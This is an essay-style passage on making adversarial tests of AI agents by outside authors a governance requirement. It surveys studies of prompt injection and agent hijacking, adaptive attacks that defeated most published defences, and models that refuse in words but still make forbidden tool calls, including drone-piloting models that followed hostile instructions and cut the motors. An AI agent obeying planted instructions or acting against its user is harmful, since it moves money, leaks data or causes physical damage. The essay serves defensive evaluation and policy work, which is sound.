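# Adversarial testing of AI agents by outside authors as a governance requirement

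## What outside-authored testing of AI agents is

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as email, a code editor or a payment system, to take several steps towards a goal. In outside-authored testing, people who did not build an agent write its safety tests. At present the builder (whoever made the part whose safety is in question) usually writes those tests, reports the results and releases the product. Under one proposal in AI governance, a builder's claim about safety would count only after outsiders had written and run attacks against the system. This kind of test, called an adversarial evaluation, searches for inputs or situations in which the system fails. The case for the proposal rests largely on evidence that builders' own tests miss failures, but it also depends on what the test examines and who qualifies as an outsider.

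### Testing actions as well as words

A chatbot does harm mostly through people who act on its output, but an agent can do harm directly, for example by sending a file or moving money. Testers have been slow to account for this difference. OpenAI acknowledges in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

This matters because a model sometimes refuses a request in words while also acting on it, as Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found in *Mind the GAP*. They connected six models, all at the frontier at the time, to simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and asked for things that the rules of those fields forbid. In one case, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while using its tools to query clinical data and export a regulatory document with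 forbidden parameters. All six models showed this mismatch between words and actions, and 219 cases remained even when the models had standing instructions to check authorisation before every tool call. Because the tools were simulated, these cases are attempts, some of which a real system might have blocked.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and measured how often matching requests led to a forbidden tool call when the model had tools available. The share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. All five models were older ones with freely downloadable weights, and the tool versions of the prompts also named the tools, so the wording changed as well as the access to tools. These figures therefore don't show how often a current commercial agent would fail, but a refusal rate measured in chat clearly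 cannot replace a test of actions. Command R looked safer than the others mainly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Judging one tool call at a time is still too narrow because, as Cartagena and Teixeira point out, calls that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful sequence. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of 262 papers. Ordinary software testing assumes that the same input gives much the same result, and that evidence about the parts, with some tests of how they fit together, supports conclusions about the whole. But an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, and its failures often come from the way its planner, memory and tools work together. Tests should therefore cover the whole course of a task, in conditions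 like those of real use.

In the first two studies, the user asked for something harmful. But an agent also reads web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Making an agent follow such instructions is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers found that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, could execute text on a malicious web page as if it were a command, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The user in such a case has done nothing wrong, so a test made up only of harmful requests from users would not reveal the problem.

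### Five roles, and what "third-party" leaves open

At a Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. One company can fill all five roles: building the system, writing the tests, running them, scoring the results, and deciding what happens next. "Third-party testing" means only that an outsider had some part in writing, running, or scoring the tests, without specifying which.

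The differences are large. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes several arrangements in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In replication testing the outsider re-runs the developer's own evaluations, sometimes with identical prompts and scoring methods. In a methodology review the outsider runs nothing and examines the design of the developer's tests. In an open-ended assessment the outsider brings methods of its own choosing. Set against the roles, with the builder's unaided testing for comparison, they look like this:

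| Arrangement | Writes the tests | Runs them | Scores them | Decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's own evaluation | Builder | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Methodology review | Builder | Builder | Builder, with outside comment | Builder |
| Replication | Builder | Outsider | Outsider, by the builder's rules | Builder |
| Open-ended assessment | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Builder |

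Only the last row has outside authorship. An outside author is a person or team that did not build the system being tested and does not answer to its builder. The author writes a set of scenarios, each with a legitimate task, a place where an attacker can act, a harmful action and a scoring rule. An outsider who runs scenarios supplied by the builder is a third-party tester but not an outside author.

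Replication can expose coding errors, biased scoring and results that depend on small changes of wording, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It can't supply attacks the builder never thought of, because it reuses the builder's test set. If outsiders write the scenarios but the builder runs them in private, the builder can adjust the system until it passes or report the best of several attempts. The proposal therefore asks outsiders to run the attacks as well as write them.

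One practical objection to outside authorship is that few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to run some tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this reason for how the company tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before release, OpenAI ran its own experiments to see whether a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous, and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. The objection is fairly convincing for large training experiments, but much less so for agents, where an attack may need little more than access to the product and somewhere to plant text.

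Whether an author "does not answer to the builder" is also a matter of degree. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, and no payment depends on the results, but its contracts require them to get its written approval before publishing. An assessor on those terms may be free to write any attack but not to disclose the results without OpenAI's approval.

### Outside of what?

Whether a test's author is an outsider depends on what is being tested. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model can write outside tests of the model. But even if it is independent of the model's maker, its tests of the agent's permission rules, approval steps and tool connections are not outside tests, because it built those parts itself.

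Different companies normally build different parts of an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that few companies run their own models apart from the makers of those three families and Chinese developers. In HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and a business customer fills in the templates and chooses which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Each of the three is an outsider to the parts the others built. A tester should therefore be asked which part of the system it did not help build, and whether the safety claim concerns that part.

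Commercial ties also complicate the question of who counts as an outside tester. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Microsoft's AI Red Team among GPT-5's external testers, along with two government bodies, the American CAISI and the British AI Security Institute. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells products that run on OpenAI's models, though it did not build GPT-5. A reader who sees the three names in one list could easily assume they are equally independent of OpenAI.

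### The idea's origin in security

Cryptographers made the underlying argument long before AI agents existed. In 1998, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier observed that anyone, from the most clueless amateur to the best in the field, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". In *Schneier's Law*, he traces the idea to Charles Babbage in 1864. He is describing people who fail to break their own cipher and mistakenly treat that as evidence that nobody can. Skill does not prevent this mistake, because designers test against the attacks they thought of, which they have already defended against. In *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, Schneier (2015) reported a case involving OSGP, a protocol for electricity grids. Researchers recovered the secret key behind its message authentication with 13 queries, and a refined attack needed only four.

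The second idea is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. It holds that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. For agents, this means a safeguard (a part added to stop harmful actions, such as a filter or a human approval step) should still work when the attacker knows its design. An outside author who has to guess at the design may fail because they lack information, and the builder will then record that failure as a success for the safeguard.

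The analogy is a better argument for requiring outside testers than for trusting their results. Schneier's standard for a cipher is years of analysis by the best people available. A cipher stays the same during those years, but an agent's builder may change its model, tools or instructions every few weeks. An agent that withstands two weeks of outside attack has passed a much weaker test than an established cipher has.

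### How many builders publish such tests

The best count comes from the latest edition of the AI Agent Index, which covers information public as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. They name three agents with documented third-party testing: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex, which leaves four agents unaccounted for. Claude Code may be one of the four, since its sample entry cites a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark was reported in the underlying model's system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests).

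Developers do not disclose much more about their more autonomous agents. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page.

The researchers used only public material and ran no tests, so "none found" in their tables does not mean that no testing took place. Companies had four weeks to correct the 30 entries, and four entries drew substantive comments. But the figures overstate outside authorship, because the field for third-party testing covers audits and attacks of any kind and does not record who wrote the tests. The entry for HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lists penetration testing by a security firm, PacketLabs, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. The number of agents with published tests by outside authors could well be lower than three.

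The code of agent projects suggests that builders rarely write their own attacks either. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) covers 157 projects. Of these, 87% had conventional software tests and 61% had security or safety tests, but only eight (5%) had tests devoted to prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. Some teams may keep such tests elsewhere, but for many agents an outside author would probably be writing the first serious attack.

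### A weak and a strong requirement

The proposal comes in two forms. In the weak form, outside tests inform a decision, but the builder remains free to decide either way. OpenAI describes its own practice this way, saying that assessors supply additional evidence that helps inform deployment decisions. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 goes no further than this.

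In the strong form, nobody may deploy the agent until outside authors have tested the safety claim and someone with the authority to refuse has accepted the evidence. This makes the test a release gate, a point a system may not pass without stated evidence. The strong form changes the last column of the table, which the weak form leaves entirely to the builder.

A law could also take a middle position, requiring outside tests without requiring anyone to act on the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, calls for legal mandates for third-party evaluations and rules on how extensive they must be. Such a mandate would stop builders from skipping the test or reducing its scope, but not necessarily from releasing the agent after a bad result.

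The main argument against a gate is that current tests are poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR how hard it is to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. A gate built on poor tests would hold back some safe agents and, worse, certify unsafe ones. Evaluators are also scarce, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in the same report, so a gate for every agent would soon cause delays. The argument against the weak form is that a builder can read a damning result and release the agent anyway. Informing the builder may well be enough for an agent that drafts emails for a person to check, but an agent that moves money or deletes records without asking is a much better candidate for a gate.

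## What builders' own tests miss

A joint experiment on agent hijacking by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction while working on the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

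The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which had resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting. They then tested the attacks on tasks they had not used during development. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

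Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so the 81% figure doesn't measure how often an agent on sale today would fail. The more lasting finding is that testing only against known attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The upgraded model resisted the attacks on AgentDojo's list much better than its predecessor had. Anyone comparing the two on that list would have thought the problem was being solved, but attackers who looked for the new model's own weaknesses found that it wasn't.

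The 11% figure, however, came from a public list of attacks, not from Anthropic's testing. CAISI compared old attacks with new ones, so the experiment cannot show whether Anthropic's staff would have found the stronger attack. Comparing a builder's tests with an outsider's requires a figure that the builder published.

### Re-tests of published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences. Most of the builders had reported attack success rates near zero. The re-test used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular system under test instead of taken from a list. The attacker tries an attack on the defended system, scores the result, uses the score to write a better attack, and repeats. The attacks came from reinforcement learning, from a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, from calculations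 on the model's internals, or from people in a public competition. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the method they expected to work best, and they set no tight limit on computing power. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

The defences used different methods, but all of them failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's stock attacks had success rates as low as 1% against this technique and a similar one, Spotlighting, but their own adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. MetaSecAlign is a model trained on examples of attacks. Its builders reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the rate in the re-test was 96%. Other builders place a separate classifier beside the model to flag suspicious text. Three of the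 four classifiers in the study failed against more than 90% of attacks, and PIGuard, the most resistant, failed against 71%. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and raises an alarm if the incoming text stops it from doing so. Its builders reported almost no missed attacks, but the attacks in the re-test got past it every time.

These are worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence at all, not what resources the attack would require. They accept that classifiers have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers. Some of the 12 defences also have little to do with agents. Circuit Breakers, for example, is meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to ignore its restrictions. The researchers tested each defence on roughly the benchmark its builders had chosen, so the rates cannot be used to rank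 the defences.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on an agent running on Vicuna-7B, and six of the eight on another running on Llama3-8B. They used 100 hijacking cases, half aimed at direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and half at stealing data. With no defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most defences lowered the Vicuna figure, in one case to 12%. Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both agents, so the defended Llama agent did far worse against them than the undefended one had against ordinary attacks.

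Zhan and colleagues measured the lower figures in this study themselves rather than taking them from the builders' claims, so only Nasr and colleagues showed that builders' published numbers did not hold up. Zhan and colleagues also gave their attackers full access to the internals of two small models that were already dated. Both teams broke Prompt Sandwiching and a detector from the company Protect AI, so the two studies do not add up to 20 separate failures.

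### What builders concede

Some builders publish the limits of their own tests. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes software that lets a language model fly a drone. A server checks every command against limits on altitude, speed and location, and requires a confirmation code for the most dangerous ones. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote 29 adversarial cases, including forged codes and flights out of the permitted zone, and the server handled them all correctly. They included four cases in which the server should allow the command, because otherwise a server that refused everything would pass every test.

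They then warn readers not to rely too much on the score. They wrote every case themselves and ran them all in simulation, and six cases only check that earlier faults remain fixed. They say the server behaved properly on "every case we could think to pose". They would give more weight to an adversarial suite by someone who did not build the server, a third-party attack on the network, and hidden instructions written against the published descriptions of the drone's tools. They consider none of these expensive.

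Ramos Silva and Burke found a gap that the 29 cases had missed when, in their own flight trials, they gave hostile instructions to language models flying simulated drones. The limits on altitude, speed and location always held, but some models kept trying, completed the confirmation step, and cut the motors. The confirmation code stops a confused or forged command, but a model that has accepted the hostile instruction can request a code and use it. The builders discovered this without any outsider, by letting a live model fly for many turns.

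A builder can also spoil a good test by learning from it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that inspects an agent's actions before they run and decides whether to allow them. The program gave the right verdict on 96.7% of 630 scenarios, which Yang calls independent because they were created after a version of the program's rules was frozen. But when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the count. The score therefore partly measures how well Yang repaired those failures, and Yang acknowledges that it does not show how the program would do on unseen cases. Patching after each failure is a sensible way to improve a product but leaves the builder without an estimate of what the next attacker will find.

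Thresholds raise the same problem less visibly. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence, CASCADE, which allows a request, blocks it or refers it to a person. They had held back no data for testing. The development records are inconsistent about how they chose the scores at which CASCADE refers or blocks a request, but in every account they used only the 5,000 samples on which they later measured its performance. The samples were also easier to classify than they looked. About two-thirds consisted of a text inside one of five standard wrappers, and the wrapper alone revealed whether the text was labelled malicious. Detection rose from 86.0% without a wrapper to 98.0% when the same text appeared inside one, and false alarms fell from 21.2% to 3.2%.

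The audit also corrected two earlier versions of the paper, the first of which had reported one component's results as the whole system's. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could find all this because they had the code and a record of every decision. An outsider with only the finished product would probably have missed most of it, which is a reason for builders to test their own work, or at least to give outsiders the records.

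Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, describes software that turns differently worded records of an agent's action into one standard description, so that a person's approval applies to the action and not to one way of writing it. Wang reports perfect scores on nine measures, using a benchmark of 384 variants of 96 scenarios. But some measures rest on very few cases, and the one for recognising risky patterns rests on six. Wang presents the scores as regression evidence, meaning that the software still handles examples its builder already knows about. Wang asks for records from third parties and deliberate attempts to fool the software, but the version for paying customers contains private components, so outsiders can fully reproduce only the public part.

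These builders deserve credit for their candour. Their admissions show why "29 out of 29" or "96.7%" should not reassure anyone who has not asked where the test cases came from, although they are not evidence that the products are unsafe. Readers can learn very little from a perfect score in particular, because a test that the system never fails cannot show where the system would start to fail.

Builders' ordinary software tests have gaps as well. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agents, focusing on the code that handles the model's output, for instance by turning its requests into tool calls. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code, ranging from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. The researchers then generated their own tests and found 122 bugs. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and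 the developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. These were programming errors, not successful attacks, but they were in the code that turns a model's decisions into actions.

### A defence that held

Outside testers do not always break the defence they test. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) re-tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model. A program checks each tool call against a list of permissions before it runs, so a hidden instruction can fool the model and still have no effect. However, a language model writes those permissions and can widen them during a task. The testers aimed their adaptive attack at this step by making the harmful action look like a routine one that somebody had already approved.

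They used three of AgentDojo's settings and an agent running on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the whole test three times. Without Progent, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. Progent's builders had reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks against it, and the outsiders' 2.6% falls within that range.

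The low average attack success rate is weaker evidence for Progent than it first appears. In the workspace setting no attack succeeded even without Progent, so a third of the average carries no information about the defence. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the gentler wording meant to fool the permission-writer also made the agent less likely to follow it. Narisetty and colleagues admit that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and left more powerful automated ones for later. They also have an interest in the outcome, since their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on the same principle. The protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

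Still, Progent differs from most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Its builders had seriously tried to defeat it before they published, and the first outsiders to repeat the exercise got much the same result. There may be more cases like this than appear in the literature, because researchers find it easier to publish a successful attack than a failed one.

### How much is due to authorship

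The re-tests changed several things at once. The attackers had not built the defences, but they were also more skilled, had more computing power, and designed their attacks for the target. Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead the 2025 re-test, had co-written a 2017 paper showing how to defeat ten detection methods. If the builders had hired the same people and given them the same computing power, the defences would presumably have failed too, so the headline figures cannot show that outside authorship made the difference.

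Some comparisons within these studies come closer to changing one thing at a time. Zhan and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text that reads like gibberish. Against the Vicuna agent, their attack text succeeded 24% of the time when they optimised it without the filter in mind and 76% when they optimised it to pass the filter. Against the Llama agent with a defence that paraphrases incoming text, optimising the attack text for the defence raised the success rate from 8% to 54%. The attackers, models and cases stayed the same. The attackers had also set up the defences themselves, though they had no stake in the defences succeeding.

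Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works. A defence called MELON runs each task twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of its design, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design. Builders have an advantage over outside testers in this respect, because they know their own defence best.

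Research on ordinary bugs supports the same conclusion. When Xiong and colleagues tried to catch 250 known past bugs in the agents, their specialised method caught 43 and the best general-purpose test generator caught two. None of these tools came from the agents' builders, so the difference is due entirely to method.

Isolating the effect of authorship would require changing a test's author and keeping everything else the same. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) comes close to this because its attackers are language models, which are easy to swap. The benchmark has 215 scenarios involving 24 business services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. Without a guard, attack success rates ranged from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Models newer than those of 2024 can evidently still be hijacked, although Dingeto and Leeney filtered the scenarios beforehand and treat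 these rates as upper bounds.

Dingeto and Leeney then trained a guard, a small classifier that screens whatever the agent's tools return. All the attacks in its training data came from two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They left out attacks by GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to test the guard against unfamiliar attackers. The guard lowered attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points across three target models, and they report that the protection carried over to the unfamiliar attackers.

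This counts against the simplest argument for outsiders, that a safeguard will struggle with anything its builder did not write. But the unfamiliar models could choose only the wording of the attacks. Dingeto and Leeney, who had also built the guard, supplied the scenarios, the types of attack and the definition of success, none of which a human outsider would have to accept. They explain that their guard detects recurring signs in the text, such as references to audit logs, and two more models given the same brief may well have produced the same signs.

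The same study measured persistence and adaptivity separately. Allowing the attacker to retry raised success by 13.6 percentage points over a single fixed attack. Letting it learn from feedback between attempts added another 8.3 points, but with only 96 cases the plausible range is from a 4-point loss to a 21-point gain, so adaptivity may have added nothing. Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers access to a model's internals, a much stronger aid than feedback from a judge, which may explain why those attackers' gains were so much larger.

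| Comparison | What changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | Attackers; attacks designed for the model | 11% to 81% |
| MetaSecAlign, Nasr and colleagues | Attackers; adaptivity; computing power | 2% to 96% |
| Gibberish filter on Vicuna, Zhan and colleagues | Adaptivity | 24% to 76% |
| Paraphrasing on Llama, Zhan and colleagues | Adaptivity | 8% to 54% |
| MELON, Nasr and colleagues | Knowledge of the defence | 76% to 95% |
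| AgentRedBench, Dingeto and Leeney | Retries allowed | Up 13.6 points |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Attackers; agent's model; both sides adaptive | 0.5–4.2% to 2.6% |

The largest jumps in the table all came with attacks designed for the target, whether or not the attackers were new. When both the builders and the outsiders used adaptive attacks, as with Progent, the attack success rate hardly changed. These few comparisons between very different systems suggest, but can't establish, that adaptivity affects the success rate more than authorship does. A proper experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give two equally skilled teams, one from the builder and one from outside, the same information, time and computing power, and have someone else score both on the same held-out cases.

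A new author may bring a different idea of what could go wrong, which attack success rates don't capture. Before its red-team exercise, CAISI added three kinds of harm that AgentDojo had not covered: running an untrusted program on the user's computer, sending large amounts of the user's data to a stranger, and emailing a tailored phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently went along with all three. Including these harms took no great skill once someone had thought of them. This is the best illustration in these studies of what a new author can add, but it is only an illustration, because AgentDojo's creators might have added the same harms eventually.

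### Would an internal red team do as well?

If skill and adaptivity account for most of the difference, a company could get much of the benefit from an internal red team of employees who attack products they did not build. The team can see the design, code and logs, and can test every new version without negotiating a contract. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand, arguing that whoever proposes a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

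Their own study suggests that a company's researchers can help to defeat its products, and publish the results, when they are free to do so. Several of the authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke, a filter called Model Armor, is a Google product. However, the team also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, so it was hardly an internal red team.

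Internal testing is weak because managers who want to release a product can decide how long the red team works, which harms it looks for and whether anyone outside hears about the results. The AI Agent Index found that companies publish no internal safety results for most prominent agents. Suppose a company's red team gets an 81% success rate with a new attack, but the company publishes only the 11% rate from a public benchmark. A customer or regulator couldn't tell this company from one whose red team tried hard and found nothing. In-house red teamers may also share the builders' assumptions about which harms are worth testing, and better attack methods don't correct those assumptions.

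An internal red team is therefore good at finding failures, but its results do little to convince anyone else that few remain. Someone who has only the builder's results should ask whether the attackers knew how the safeguards worked, whether they designed attacks for the version now available, and whether the final score came from cases that nobody had used for patching or setting thresholds. If any answer is no, even a good score is not enough. If all the answers are yes, the results are probably sufficient unless the agent's mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. In that case, the builder should also let outsiders choose some of the harms to test and publish what they find.

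## Stating the claim and choosing who tests it

No attack can disprove the bare statement that an agent is safe. If an outside author makes the agent leak a customer list, the builder can reply that "safe" meant something else, or that no real customer would use the agent that way. A testable safety claim rules out such replies by specifying in advance which agent the builder means, what the attacker can do, which outcome counts as harm, and how often it may occur.

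Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. One of its examples is a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People often take a high score as proof that the model reasons like an expert mathematician, although the test covered only competition problems. Agent builders make the same mistake when they treat a good score against a list of known attacks as proof that an agent resists hijacking in general.

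### A claim about an invented agent

Imagine a company that sells an agent for paying invoices. The agent and all its details are invented. It reads invoices that arrive by email, looks up each supplier in the customer's register, and sends payment orders to the bank. The builder's brochure promises "safe, automatic payments". As a claim that outsiders could test, the promise might have these parts:

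| Part of the claim | Invented invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with a fixed model, standing instructions and settings |
| Tools | Invoice inbox, supplier register, payment orders to the bank |
| Permissions | Pays approved payees up to $5,000 alone; asks a clerk about everything else |
| What the attacker controls | The text of one incoming invoice |
| What the attacker knows | How the agent and its safeguards work, but no passwords |
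| Harmful action | A payment to any bank account not on the approved list when the test began, with or without the clerk's approval |
| Tolerated rate | 1% of attempts |

The claim to be tested is that someone who controls the text of one incoming invoice can cause a payment to an unapproved payee in at most 1% of attempts.

The harmful action needs the most careful wording. A planted instruction might tell the agent that an approved supplier has changed banks. If the test identified payees by name, a payment to the thief's account would look legitimate. The instruction might also get the agent to add the thief to the approved list before paying. The invented claim therefore counts a payment as harmful if the account number was not on the approved list at the start. It includes payments that the clerk approved because the agent's summary was misleading, since the customer loses the money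 either way.

The version and tools belong in the claim because they affect the result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that the prompt format, model settings and environment are all part of what a test of any agent measures. If the builder of the invoice agent switches to a new model after the test, the old result no longer supports the claim. The paper also warns that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test setup. A broken setup can also produce a false success. If the simulated bank rejected every payment order because of a formatting error, the agent would get a perfect score.

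How much protection a 1% attack success rate offers depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who sends 100 invoices, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one payment. If the agent would process that many invoices from a stranger, the builder should claim a lower rate or limit the number of tries. An average can also hide an attack that always works. If testers run 100 scenarios equally often, and one succeeds every time while the others always fail, the average is 1% and the claim holds. But an attacker who found the successful attack would keep using it. Whoever commissions the test should ask for the rate in each scenario as well as the average.

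A builder can also make a claim true by making it narrow. The invented claim does not cover paying an approved supplier twice, revealing the customer's bank balance, or an attacker who sends an invoice and then a forged email confirming it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists overconfidence about what adversaries can't do among the common flaws in safety arguments, and the assumption that an attacker "controls one invoice" deserves suspicion for that reason. The people who will rely on the claim should therefore agree its wording with the builder, and the testers should be free to report harms outside it.

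Some important claims do not fit this form. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents. Anthropic named the models and said which future models the argument would cover, but gave no rate that an attacker could exceed. Reviewers of such a claim have to judge the whole argument. A claim with a rate works better for hijacking, where a tester can repeat the attack and see whether the money moved.

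### Who could test it

Government institutes have no product to sell and may have access to classified knowledge that builders lack. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that in November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint pre-release test of a model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they later used for their hijacking experiment. They tested its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software, and got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. But the American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and concentrated on risks to national security, so the builder of an invoice agent could not expect much of its time.

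Governments may be more useful to such a builder as a source of methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya.

Nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, have specialist staff and can operate on donations. However, they are small and mostly study catastrophic risks from the most capable models, rather than harms such as a stolen supplier payment.

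Commercial firms can grow with demand and are the obvious choice for testing ordinary business software. Their weakness is that they want more business, often from the companies they test. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI mainly sells AI training data, so the developers it might test are also potential customers. Developers could decide whether to share their results with AI safety institutes, so the arrangement was more useful as a service to them than as a check on them.

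Academics are usually free to choose their targets and publish what they find, but they often lack access and legal protection. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) describes a 2024 workshop where speakers called for "safe harbors", legal and technical protections for people who test AI systems from outside. Academics also work to their own timetable, so their results may arrive after the builder has stopped selling the version they tested.

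Bounty hunters are independent testers who earn a reward for each flaw they report. The workshop's organisers noted that software companies had built reporting channels, legal protections and rewards for this work, and that general-purpose AI had no equivalent yet. A bounty brings in many people with different ideas, which helps find attacks, but whoever runs it normally hears only about the successes. Five fraudulent payments would disprove a claim that the invoice agent never pays a thief, but showing whether it does so more than 1% of the time would require a log of every attempt.

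Rival developers have the skill and equipment that other testers may lack. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic reported "concerning behavior" by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users sought help with misuse, and OpenAI reported that the Claude 4 models did less well on some jailbreaking tests. So rivals sometimes publish unflattering findings about each other. But both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models for the exercise, so the results reveal little about the complete products.

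Elon Musk has since suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some people think this is unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. A rival also has commercial reasons to exaggerate a flaw, or to overlook one in return for the same favour. The builder of the invoice agent would have good reason not to show a competitor how the agent's safeguards work.

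For that agent, a commercial security firm or an academic team looks most practical. A commercial firm with a good contract may be more independent in practice than a nonprofit that needs the builder's permission to publish.

### What to settle before the test

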